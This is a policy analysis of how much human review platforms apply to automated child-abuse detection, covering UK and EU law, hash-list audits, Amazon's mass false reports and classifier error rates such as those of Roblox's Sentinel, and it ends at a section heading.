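Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act treats a company that follows the relevant measures in these codes as complying with its duties, but a company can also meet those duties in other ways.

The measure on hash matching for CSAM has been part of the code since Ofcom finalised the first version in December 2024. According to Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code*, which covers "user-to-user" services where people share content with each other, it applies to these services:

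- services at high risk of image-based CSAM that either have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or provide file storage and sharing
- large services at medium or high risk of image-based CSAM

Under Ofcom's measure, providers should use perceptual hash matching to detect CSAM and swiftly take it down. The measure covers only images and videos that users communicate publicly, so it does not require companies to scan private messages. Providers should also have a policy for human moderators to review "an appropriate proportion" of the detected content. Ofcom does not give a percentage or specify whether the review should come before or after the takedown.

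It does set out what a provider should consider when choosing the proportion:

- The less accurate the matching, the more review it needs. The provider should judge accuracy from regular checks of the technology, moderators' findings and users' complaints.
- Moderators should give priority to content that is more likely to be a false positive.
- The provider should take into account the importance of minimising false reports to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which receives such reports in the UK, or to its foreign equivalents.

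In terms of the decision rule, Ofcom asks providers to review more when q is higher and to recognise that H is especially large for reports to the police. A service could, for example, review every near match before reporting it and a random 5% of exact matches after reporting them. It would have to record what proportion it intends to review and why, and count how many matches it reviewed and how many were false positives. It should also reassess the balance between precision and recall at least every six months.

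The phrase "an appropriate proportion" leaves companies a great deal of discretion. Two services with the same software could review 2% and 50% of their matches and both claim to have followed the code. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, criticised other Ofcom proposals, including one on detecting fraud, for describing an evaluation process without setting concrete parameters. She pointed out that human rights law requires clarity and certainty. The same criticism applies here. But a fixed percentage would also have problems, because the right amount of review depends on error rates, which vary widely between services. Ofcom can at least check the written records.

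The legal standard for removing content is also lower than the standard for convicting a person. Under the Act, a provider should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that the elements of an offence are present and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Removing an image on that basis does not establish that the user is guilty, which is another reason to decide what to do about the image separately from what to do about the user.

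Ofcom has gone into more detail on intimate image abuse, the sharing of sexual images of someone without their consent. Its hash-matching measure for these images took effect by 30 September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026). The lists of hashes may include "unverified" ones, which were added without anyone establishing that the original was an intimate image. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the provider should review the first match to each unverified hash. It may take down later matches without individual review if it is confident enough in the results. This uses reviewers efficiently, because a single check can catch a bad entry before it produces thousands of wrong takedowns.

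Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) comes closest to an official version of the decision rule. The factors it lists are the provider's confidence in the technology, the severity of harm to the people shown or to viewers, and the effect of a mistake on the user, such as lost access or income. Under the guidance, less review may be appropriate if review would delay a takedown and the provider is highly confident in its matches. For actions with a high impact on the user, the provider should consider how far and how quickly it can reverse them.

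The guidance also distinguishes review that decides what happens to an item from review that checks how well the system works. The second kind should include some content that the software did not flag, so that the provider can find out what the software missed. None of this guidance formally applies to CSAM, but a company could take the same approach to CSAM.

### The changes before Parliament

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced further measures. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology to find previously unidentified CSAM. It also extends hash matching to more services, including pornography sites where users share content, and recommends banning users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

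These measures are not yet in force. The online safety minister, Murray (2026), explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that either House of Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. The Society for Computers & Law expects them to take effect from early 2027.

Review before action matters more when a service bans people based on software that looks for new images. That software will have a higher q than hash matching, and a ban has a much higher H than a takedown. Automatically banning everyone the classifier flags would therefore skip review where the decision rule most strongly favours it. Blocking the image while a person reviews the case would avoid most of the harm of waiting.

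Another of the new measures already takes this approach. Murray says it will protect children from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds, which select posts for users to see, while the provider assesses the content. If the post turns out to be lawful, its author has temporarily lost some of their audience but kept the post and the account.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which isn't specific to child safety, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Hiding one post for an hour is unlikely to qualify. Closing an account that someone relies on for email, photographs and work might well qualify, and a report naming them to the police is even more likely to.

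Article 22 has three exceptions, which let a company make such a decision automatically if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a platform could show that automatic closure was necessary for its contract with users, it could therefore close an account first and provide human review on request.

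Merely approving the software's output doesn't count as human involvement. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A platform could have the same problem if its reviewers get a few seconds per case and can't see the surrounding messages.

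The UK has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions as long as people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life.

### The EU's temporary rules on scanning messages

Regulation 2021/1232, the EU's temporary exception for voluntary scanning, contains the clearest legal requirement for human review before action. Messaging and email providers that rely on the exception must not report previously unidentified material or suspected grooming to law enforcement or organisations such as NCMEC "without prior human confirmation". They must also ensure general human oversight of the scanning and, where necessary, human intervention.

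If a classifier flags a new photograph in a user's email, a person must confirm it before the company sends a report. If the photograph matches a known abuse image, the company can report it without that step. The regulation does not require the same confirmation before the company blocks the image or suspends the account, although the GDPR still applies to those decisions.

The distinction broadly agrees with the decision rule, since it requires review for the kinds of flag that are most often wrong and for the action that is hardest to undo. It is less helpful with near matches, because the regulation does not specify how similar a file has to be to a known image to count as previously identified. A cautious company would therefore have a person confirm its less certain near matches too.

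The exception lapsed in April 2026, along with its requirement for human confirmation. In March, Parliament had supported a narrower version, limited to known material and content flagged by users or trusted organisations. This version would have excluded the classifier flags for which human confirmation matters most, but it did not become law before the deadline.

The reinstated exception lasts until 3 April 2028. Bicer (2026), in *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*, reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 23 July. The exception still covers grooming as well as images, and IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension, but the Bigger Fight Over Encrypted Messages* lists human review among the safeguards providers must follow. The main change is that the exception excludes messaging services where end-to-end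 encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*.

### The proposed permanent regulation

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order a company to scan its service. The company would have to ensure regular human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention, in particular when it detected potential errors or potential grooming. This is looser than the temporary rule because it does not clearly require a person to confirm every new image before the company reports it.

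The proposal would add a later check by a new EU centre, which would receive companies' reports, filter out those that were manifestly unfounded, and forward the rest to Europol and national police. That could spare some users a police investigation, but staff at the centre would still see their private pictures. The centre would also have to deal with every false alarm that companies had not caught themselves.

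In November 2025, the Council adopted a position that drops compulsory scanning and makes the voluntary exception permanent. If the exception carried over unchanged, a person would still have to confirm new material or grooming before it was reported. The Council and Parliament are still negotiating, so that requirement is currently due to expire with the temporary rules in April 2028.

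## Reviewing matches to known abuse images

The EU's temporary rules let companies report matches to known images without a person confirming them. These matches are usually right, but the software may mistake one image for another, or the image on the list may not be CSAM. Exact matching hardly ever confuses two images, but it still flags copies of any image that was listed by mistake.

### How the software finds a match

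MD5, a widely used function for exact matching, turns the contents of any file into a string of 32 characters. Nobody can turn the string back into the picture, so companies can keep a list of strings for known abuse images without keeping the images themselves.

Two unrelated files could share an MD5 string by accident, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings. Even with 12 million strings on the list, an unrelated upload has about a 1 in 3 × 10³¹ chance of matching one. In *United States v. Brillhart*, a US appeals court opinion about a match in a Gmail account, Newsom (2026) concluded that a computer comparing hashes is almost certainly less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them.

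Near matching uses a different kind of function from exact matching, one that turns each image into a string recording its rough visual features. The distance between two images is the number of positions at which their strings differ.

| Image | String | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – |
| Smaller copy of it | 1011 0010 1010 0101 | 1 |
| Unrelated beach photograph | 0011 1010 0110 1100 | 5 |

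The software flags only the copy at a threshold of 2, but also flags the beach photograph at a threshold of 5. A platform should therefore store the distance with every near match and measure how often matches are wrong at each distance, as it would for a classifier's scores.

It should also ask whether a supplier's error rate is per comparison or per upload. PhotoDNA's estimated false positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. If that is the rate for comparing two images, the risk for each upload is much higher, because the software compares each upload with the whole list. With 12.1 million images on the list, about one harmless upload in 4,000 could produce a false match. If the rate is already per upload, at most about one in 50 billion would.

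Exact and near matches can appear in the same review queue. Coop, a free moderation tool from the non-profit ROOST, uses near matching for images and exact matching for videos. Reviewers need to see which method produced a flag, because a near match is more likely than an exact match to be a different image.

### Who checks the lists

By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, says in its guide *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) Identification and Reporting for U.S. Based Companies* (2022) that NCMEC tries to supply several types of hash for each file, so there are probably fewer images than hashes.

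NCMEC's minimum of three reviews per file is stricter than the practice at some other organisations. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) describes five organisations that maintain hash databases, four for CSAM and one for terrorist material. Two require three reviews of every image. Another went from three reviews to two after finding that the third added little, and a fourth varies the number with the difficulty of the image. The fifth lets its members add hashes without a fixed review procedure.

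The researchers also ran an experiment with experts from the Dutch National Police. When two reviewers classified images and videos without seeing each other's votes, they agreed in 89.4% of cases. On a second set, where they could see earlier votes, agreement rose to 97.1%. Some of that increase may have come from reviewers following a colleague rather than making better decisions. Even with earlier votes visible, adding a third reviewer exposed a disagreement in 8.4% of cases.

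The experiment suggests that a hash list based on one person's judgement will contain more mistakes than one based on several independent judgements. But its percentages can't be used to estimate how many entries on a hash list are wrong. An officer had chosen the test files to cover a range of ages and severity, so they may have been harder to judge than usual, and databases that require reviewers to agree leave out disputed files.

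When reviewers disagreed, it was often because one recognised a picture as part of a known series of abuse images and the other did not. Dutch case law allows an image that looks harmless on its own to count as CSAM if another image in the series shows explicit abuse. A platform's reviewer who opens a match to such an image may see an ordinary picture and wrongly clear it. Before treating the listing as a mistake, the platform should ask the organisation that listed the image why it did so.

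### The audit of NCMEC's list

The best evidence about the quality of a list comes from Concentrix (2024), a content moderation company that audited NCMEC's CSAM list in late 2023. Its moderators reviewed all 538,922 unique images and videos on the list, each of them twice, against the US federal definition of child pornography. They found 59 exceptions, or about 0.011%:

- 50 did not meet the federal definition.
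- 5 were cartoons or anime that did not meet it.
- 2 were damaged videos that would not play.
- 2 were sexual images in which the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

NCMEC removed all 59 entries from the list within five business days. Concentrix does not say whether anyone revisited the reports or account closures those entries may already have caused.

The audit was not fully independent. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000, and used NCMEC's review system and protocols. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already judged every file to be CSAM, and the Dutch experiment suggests that knowing this would make them more likely to agree.

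The nine moderators also worked quickly. They carried out almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their working time on them. If they worked eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds per file, and most of the files were videos. That may be long enough to recognise unmistakable abuse, but it is very little time to decide whether someone is 17 or 18. The audit is therefore good evidence that few entries were obviously wrong, but weaker evidence about entries where the person's age was borderline.

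The share of wrong entries on a list can also differ greatly from the share of wrong matches. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries, one of which is a lawful picture of an adult. Each correct entry produces 10 matches a month, but the lawful picture is popular and produces 1,000. Only 0.01% of the entries are wrong, but about 1% of the matches are. A lawful picture could realistically produce many more matches than a correct entry, because people can share lawful pornography openly but have to hide CSAM.

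The audit covered only one list, as it stood in 2023. NCMEC also runs a separate platform where companies share hashes with each other, according to an NCMEC official on a page published by Google. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, also provides hashes through NCMEC and verifies its own entries, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. In 2022 NCMEC was also sharing about 244,000 hashes of "sexually exploitative" content, its term for pictures of identified victims that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. A platform should record which list produced each match, since a match to an exploitative image does not by itself show that the user had CSAM.

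### What "apparent" and "unconfirmed" should trigger

Some hashes come with a tag that describes how sure someone was that the image was CSAM. NCMEC's tags include "apparent" and "unconfirmed" CSAM. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how a Florida federal judge interpreted these tags in a 2025 order that the court has since withdrawn. The judge considered a match to "apparent" CSAM enough to require a report. He took "unconfirmed" to mean that someone at NCMEC could not determine that the image was CSAM, presumably because the person's age was unclear, and thought the company should investigate further before reporting it.

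The order no longer has legal force, but the distinction is still sensible. A platform can handle an "apparent" match like other matches from the same list. An "unconfirmed" match should go to a reviewer before the platform reports the user or closes the account.

Pfefferkorn doubts that review will always help, because a moderator may be no better than NCMEC at telling a 17-year-old from an adult. However, the moderator may have information that the person who tagged the image didn't, such as other pictures from the same set or a message that mentions the person's age. If the moderator still can't tell, a more experienced specialist should decide, and any report should describe the age as uncertain.

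None of this works if the platform doesn't receive the tag. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that Verizon, the defendant in the Florida case, denied that NCMEC tells it when an image is "unconfirmed". A platform should find out which tags its supplier passes on, and treat entries as unconfirmed unless it can establish that someone confirmed them.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon used near matching so loosely that almost all its matches were wrong. Its software compared billions of items of AI training data from the public web with hashes of known CSAM. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon reported the matches to NCMEC through its Amazon AI Services account, which filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025. After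 reviewing the 2025 matches by hand, Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives, leaving 4,376.

The loose threshold made sense for cleaning training data. If Amazon scanned at least 2 billion items, it removed no more than about 1 harmless item in 1,800, which would hardly affect a model's training. Amazon's mistake was using the same threshold for reports. It could have removed every loose match and reported only the closest ones, or only those a reviewer had confirmed.

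A small check would have revealed the problem. If the error rate was similar throughout the year, a reviewer who opened 100 random matches in January would probably have found at most one image of CSAM. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would have taken less than an hour.

NCMEC had little chance of noticing the mistakes itself. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the file or even its hash, and that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. The reports also gave almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online, so nobody could act on them.

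The press misread NCMEC's figures on AI-related reports. NCMEC's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from AI-generated images to old abuse images found in training data. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of these concerned AI-generated material. A press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim. The newspaper issued a correction the next day, describing the total as a combination of AI-generated material and attempts to create it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this was still wrong.

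Bloomberg's January 2026 article corrected that misunderstanding but encouraged another, because its headline, as carried by The Star, said Amazon had found a "high volume" of child sex abuse material. The article quoted Amazon's admission that many matches were false, but nobody outside the company knew how many until Amazon published its review.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts Amazon's reports separately from the rest of the 1.5 million AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. If Amazon AI Services also marked its 30,759 reports in 2024 as AI-related, they made up nearly half of the 67,000 AI-related reports that the European Commission cites for that year.

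Amazon told Bloomberg that it lacked the data for actionable reports because of how it had sourced the material. In a letter to Senator Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said it had since found web addresses for some of the confirmed CSAM and given them to NCMEC, which can use them to get the material removed. It also said it had added filters that "substantially reduce" false positives, and it promised more detailed reports. These changes target the main faults in the 2025 reports. NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services improved significantly in early 2026, but Amazon has not given a new error rate.

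### Yahoo, Google and Amazon Photos

Amazon's photo storage service, Amazon Photos, by contrast, has reviewers verify every match found by its software, which comes from Thorn. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing those would have taken about 180 hours, which is little work for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon does not say how many matches its reviewers rejected, so the figures do not show how much difference the review made.

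Yahoo also has a person review every file before reporting it, according to the Brillhart opinion. When it investigated Richard Brillhart's email accounts in 2021, its staff confirmed all 241 suspected images and videos. Reviewing every file gives strong protection against wrong matches, but staff have to look at abuse material that experts may already have classified many times.

Under the procedure that Newsom describes, a Google employee who confirms that a file is CSAM can add its hash and a category to an internal list. If an exact copy appears in another account, Google relies on that earlier decision, and its software reports the copy without anyone opening it. Files that match nothing on the list go to a reviewer. In Brillhart's Google accounts, reviewers confirmed three files as CSAM and the software matched a fourth.

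For exact copies, Google's approach seems the best of the three, because a second look at an identical file rarely adds anything. But one employee's mistake could affect every later user who has the same file. The court heard a lot about how reliably hashes identify a file, but that evidence doesn't show how often Google's reviewers label files wrongly. The error rate of 0.54% that Google reported to the European Commission suggests that its reviewers also check at least some hash matches, and that a few are wrong. A company that copies this approach should have a second person confirm each new entry, or regularly audit a random sample of the list.

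### Apple's abandoned design

In 2021, Apple proposed having a person review matches only after several had appeared in the same account. The plan used NeuralHash, Apple's own near-matching system, and Apple dropped the plan after criticism, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*.

Requiring several matches greatly reduces the number of innocent people whose photos a reviewer sees. Suppose 100 million innocent users each store 10,000 photos, and the software wrongly matches one photo in a million.

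| Matches required before review | Innocent accounts reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million |
| 2 | About 5,000 |
| 3 | About 17 |

These numbers are valid only if false matches are independent. False matches may come in groups, for instance if a user has 20 nearly identical photos, or a set of lawful pictures that someone added to the list of known abuse images by mistake, so a person still needs to look at the matches before the company acts on them.

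The drawback is that the company would ignore an account with only one known image. In the case Google describes, a report about a single known image led police to three children who were being abused. When an image exactly matches a well-checked list, the company has little reason to wait for a second match. Waiting makes more sense for near matches in private storage, where an unnecessary review intrudes on someone's family photographs.

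### A routing rule

The following rule combines the type of match, the quality of the list and the consequence for the user. It assumes the illustrative harms from the previous section. With those harms, a platform should review matches before reporting them if more than about 0.8% are wrong, and before closing an account if more than about 1% are.

| Match | Image | Police report | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
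| Exact, list checked by several people and audited | Block at once | Send automatically and check a random sample | Close automatically, unless the policy depends on intent |
| Exact, list checked by one person or in an unknown way | Block at once | Review the first match to each entry, then automate | Wait for the same review |
| Near, error rate at that distance below 0.8% | Block at once | Send automatically and check a random sample | Close automatically, unless the policy depends on intent |
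| Near, error rate higher or unknown | Block at once | Review first | Review first |
| "Unconfirmed" tag or exploitative image | Hide during review | Report only if the review supports it | Review first |

Where the policy depends on intent, a reviewer should read the surrounding messages before the platform closes the account.

If a platform checks about 375 randomly chosen near matches at a given distance and finds no mistakes, it can handle matches at that distance automatically until it changes its software or list.

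Reviewing only the first match works for exact copies because every later match is the same file. But two near matches to the same list entry may be different pictures, so confirming one doesn't confirm the other. Once a reviewer has confirmed a near match, the platform can add that file's exact hash to its own list and handle further copies automatically.

An automatic report should state that nobody at the company opened the file, because US appeals courts disagree about whether police then need a warrant to open it. It should also include the file, the type of match, the distance between the hashes and the source of the hash list, so that NCMEC can check the match.

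If a reviewer thinks an entry is wrong, a second reviewer should look at it. If the second reviewer agrees, the platform should stop using the entry, tell the organisation that supplied it, and find every report and account closure it caused. The platform can then withdraw those reports and restore the accounts without waiting for each user to appeal.

A person should review the matches whenever one entry or system suddenly produces far more than usual. Amazon AI Services went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. A platform could set its software to pause automatic reports after, say, a fivefold rise, until a person has opened a sample of the new matches.

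## Reviewing new images and conversations

When a classifier flags a new photograph, the reviewer is the first person to judge it, whereas experts have already judged a picture that matches a well-checked hash list. The decision may depend on how old someone is, where the picture came from or why a user sent it, and the file often includes none of this information.

New images are also more likely to lead police to a child nobody has found yet. In one case Google describes, it reported pictures of young children in a classroom. Some of the pictures were new to Google, and the account holder appeared to have taken them. The report led to the identification of two children, who are now safe.

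### How classifiers score images

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features and combines them into a score. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting it until it gives abusive pictures higher scores than harmless ones. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* explains that Thorn trains its classifiers on confirmed CSAM from NCMEC and other partners, whereas some general moderation tools combine age recognition with a detector for adult pornography.

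Thorn's criticism of that shortcut is sound, though Thorn has a product to sell. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in web pictures. They used ordinary pictures because law and ethics ruled out experiments on CSAM. On their larger test set, the best image-only method found 87.9% of the pictures showing a child and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others.

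Suppose a site hosts 100,000 sexual images, 10 of which show a child. If that method worked equally well there, it would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10,900 pictures of adults, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

In July 2026, Thorn added separate labels for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content to help reviewers decide which files to open first. A picture that scores high for nudity and low for sexual content might be a family photograph, but a reviewer would still have to look at it.

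### How classifiers score text

Hive, a company that sells moderation software, offers a text classifier built by Thorn. The classifier scores each passage on seven labels, such as whether the text clearly refers to a minor. One label, for discussion of child sexual abuse, covers both fantasies about abuse and outrage at it. A high score therefore identifies only the subject, and a reviewer has to work out the author's attitude.

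A large language model can do similar work from written instructions and a few examples. Meta uses one to find advertisements that look harmless but that the company strongly suspects direct people to illegal material elsewhere. A reviewer can't tell whether such a flag is correct without knowing where the advertisement leads.

Detecting grooming is harder, partly because good training data is scarce. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) notes that most studies classify whole chats as grooming or not grooming, which does little to prevent harm. Recent work on prevention has mostly used chats from sting operations, in which adults posed as children. Real victims write differently from these decoys, so a model trained on those chats may miss grooming in a conversation with a child.

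### Published precision and recall

Two other recent papers give error rates for related tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes software that looks for children in camera footage. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) used a general-purpose language model to look for unsafe conversations on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. The table also includes the results Yubo gave the European Commission, which are the only ones from a system that looks for CSAM and grooming on a live service.

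| Task | Precision | Recall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a child in a web picture, image only | 62.0% | 87.9% | Creţu and colleagues |
| Spot a child in a web picture, image and caption | 35.2% | 93.9% | Creţu and colleagues |
| Spot a child in camera footage, loose setting | 64% | 83% | The software's developers |
| Spot a child in camera footage, strict setting | 90% | 60% | The software's developers |
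| Find unsafe conversations on Roblox | 31.4% | 71.4% | Kaushik and Hasan |
| Flag new CSAM and grooming, 2024 | 87% | Not given | Yubo |

The precision figures for web pictures apply only where about 17% of the images show a child, as in the test set.

Loosening the camera software's threshold finds more children but raises more wrong flags. For every 100 children, the loose setting finds 83 and raises about 47 wrong flags, while the strict setting finds 60 and raises about 7. Both settings score 0.72 on F1, a common summary measure of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* argues that the child-protection organisation using the software should choose the setting, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter more. The test had only 58 items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

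Suppliers often publish how many items their software flags, not how many of those flags were right. According to Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026), its software flagged more than 3.84 million files as possible new CSAM in 2025. It also flagged 1.3 million of the 318.5 million lines of text it processed, or about 0.4%. According to Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024), Hive's chief executive declined to share error figures with a reporter when the company began offering Thorn's image classifier in 2024. He said only that platforms would not want a tool whose flags were wrong 99 times out of 100, which doesn't rule out a tool that is wrong 90 times out of 100.

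### The hard cases

The software may wrongly flag family and medical photographs because they show a child's bare skin. Under US law, a picture of a naked child is not CSAM unless it shows sexually explicit conduct. Pictures that sexualise a child without showing abuse are a grey area. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) gives the example of a family picture of a young child in a bikini, which some studies include in this wider category.

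The reviewer needs to know where the picture was and what surrounded it. A beach photograph among 200 others in a private holiday album is probably innocent. If a stranger has copied the same photograph into a collection with sexual captions, the platform should remove it and review the account. For a medical picture, a message to a doctor may be enough to show why it was taken. Google closed the account of one father who had photographed his son for a doctor.

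Looking longer at a picture of a young-looking adult may not help a reviewer judge the person's age. The reviewers in the child-labour project could neither confirm nor reject the software's age estimates from the cropped images alone. Those faces were tiny and badly lit, but people also struggle to judge age from clear photographs. The surrounding pictures and messages can help, as can the original publisher's age records. Reviewers should also be able to record the age as unclear instead of having to choose between "adult" and "child".

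Sexual images teenagers make of themselves can be CSAM even if nobody pressured them. The reviewer should read what came before the image, check both users' ages and find out whether anyone passed it on. Two 16-year-olds who exchanged pictures need a different response from a 16-year-old whom an adult threatened. In either case, the platform can tell the teenager about services that help remove these images, such as Report Remove in the UK or NCMEC's Take It Down.

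Drawings and AI-generated images raise a legal question as well as a factual one. German law criminalizes only some conduct involving cartoon-like depictions, and other countries draw the line elsewhere. Some classifiers treat artwork the same way as photographs. Hive's software does so for some types of content, according to the company's *Visual Moderation*. Google's policy covers computer-generated images that look just like a real child and altered images of an identifiable child.

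A reviewer needs to decide whether the image looks real and whether it depicts an identifiable child, and to know which country's law applies. If the reviewer can't tell whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated, it is safer to treat it as a photograph, because dismissing a real photograph could leave a child with an abuser, while treating an AI-generated image as real wastes investigators' time.

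Survivors who write about their abuse use many of the same words as offenders. The reviewer should read the whole post and check where it appeared, since a post in a support group is very different from a message offering to trade images. An adult's account of past abuse usually needs no enforcement. If the writer is still a child, or names an abuser who still has access to children, the reviewer should escalate the case even though the writer has done nothing wrong.

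A reviewer can easily misread a joke between peers without knowing who is talking. A crude remark between two 14-year-olds who have been friends for years may break a platform's rules on language without being exploitation. The same remark from an adult stranger could be an attempt to find out how a child will react. The reviewer needs to know the users' ages, how long they have known each other and how the recipient responded. If the joke includes an actual abuse image, the platform must remove and report the image, whatever the sender meant.

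### Why one message is seldom enough

Grooming often starts with friendly questions that children also ask each other. A question about where someone lives means little alone, but it is more worrying if the same person has also asked whether the child's parents are home and suggested moving to another app. Filters that check one message at a time can't use that context. TechSpot reported that Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said the company's older filters checked only one or a few lines of text.

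Checking messages one at a time would also produce too many flags. Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. If one in a million were flagged, reviewers would receive 6,100 flags a day. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 190 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Roblox's Sentinel

Since late 2024, Roblox has run a system called Sentinel that combines evidence across a user's messages. Roblox (2025) describes how Sentinel works, and the company has released the software for other companies to use.

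Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. It then compares the message with two collections of examples. The "positive" collection comes from users with a long record of good behaviour. The "negative" collection has about 13,000 examples from conversations in which Roblox's moderators had already found clear violations.

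To compare two embeddings, a and b, Sentinel uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. A message closer to the negative examples gets a higher risk score. Sentinel drops messages that resemble neither set of examples. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the positive examples and "Where are you from?" is closer to the negative ones. Many innocent users ask where someone is from, so Sentinel looks for a continuing pattern instead of sending a user to a reviewer for one such message.

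A simple average could hide that pattern, because most of an offender's messages may be harmless. Sentinel therefore measures skewness, which shows whether a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) ÷ standard deviation)³

Suppose one user sends ten messages, five scoring 0.1 and five scoring 0.3. Another sends nine scoring 0.12 and one scoring 0.92. Both average 0.2, but skewness is 0 for the first user and about 2.7 for the second. Skewness also keeps users from looking dangerous merely because they send more messages. But as the example shows, one odd message can produce a high value, so a company that adopts the method should also require several worrying messages before it flags anyone.

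Trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, investigate the users Sentinel flags. Their decisions feed back into the example collections. This helps the system keep up with new behaviour, but it could reinforce a mistake if analysts repeatedly misjudge the same kind of chat. A second analyst should check new examples before they are added to the collections.

Roblox says Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. It attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach, and says it caught many of them before anyone could file a complaint. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many flags its analysts rejected. Roblox explains in the notes accompanying the software that the system puts recall ahead of precision, so analysts should expect many false alarms. That is a reasonable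 choice when human investigators make the decision, but it would be a bad one if a flag led automatically to a ban.

### What the independent study found

Without access to Roblox's systems, Kaushik and Hasan's team recorded the public chat in four popular games during 2024 and 2025, and extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox's filter had partly masked about 4% of the messages, and the researchers wanted to know what it had left visible.

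They divided the chat into nearly 39,000 blocks of 50 messages and had a language model label each one. On 2,000 blocks they had labelled by hand, the model flagged 71.4% of the unsafe ones, but only 31.4% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. They then read a selection of the blocks it had labelled unsafe with high confidence. They judged that 54 of 80 grooming labels and 39 of 80 sexual-content labels were correct.

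The 54 blocks included users asking children their age, seeking to meet them and trying to move them to other apps. The blocks are good evidence that the filter let through conversations that should have worried Roblox, but weaker evidence of how common grooming is, because the team chose them to cover different games and kinds of harm and could not check anyone's age. Two of the games involve role-playing, where children may act out scenes that look alarming in a transcript. A block of 50 messages from a busy server can also mix several conversations.

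The study also can't show whether Sentinel works. Sentinel runs in the background and leads to an investigation, so a message could stay on screen while the system was counting it against the sender. Kaushik and Hasan conclude that Roblox makes its decisions largely one message at a time, which fits the filter they observed but not the system Roblox describes. Even if Sentinel flagged these users, the children had already read the messages. Roblox could help settle whether Sentinel works by letting independent researchers check what happened to a sample of such users.

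### How much of a conversation to open

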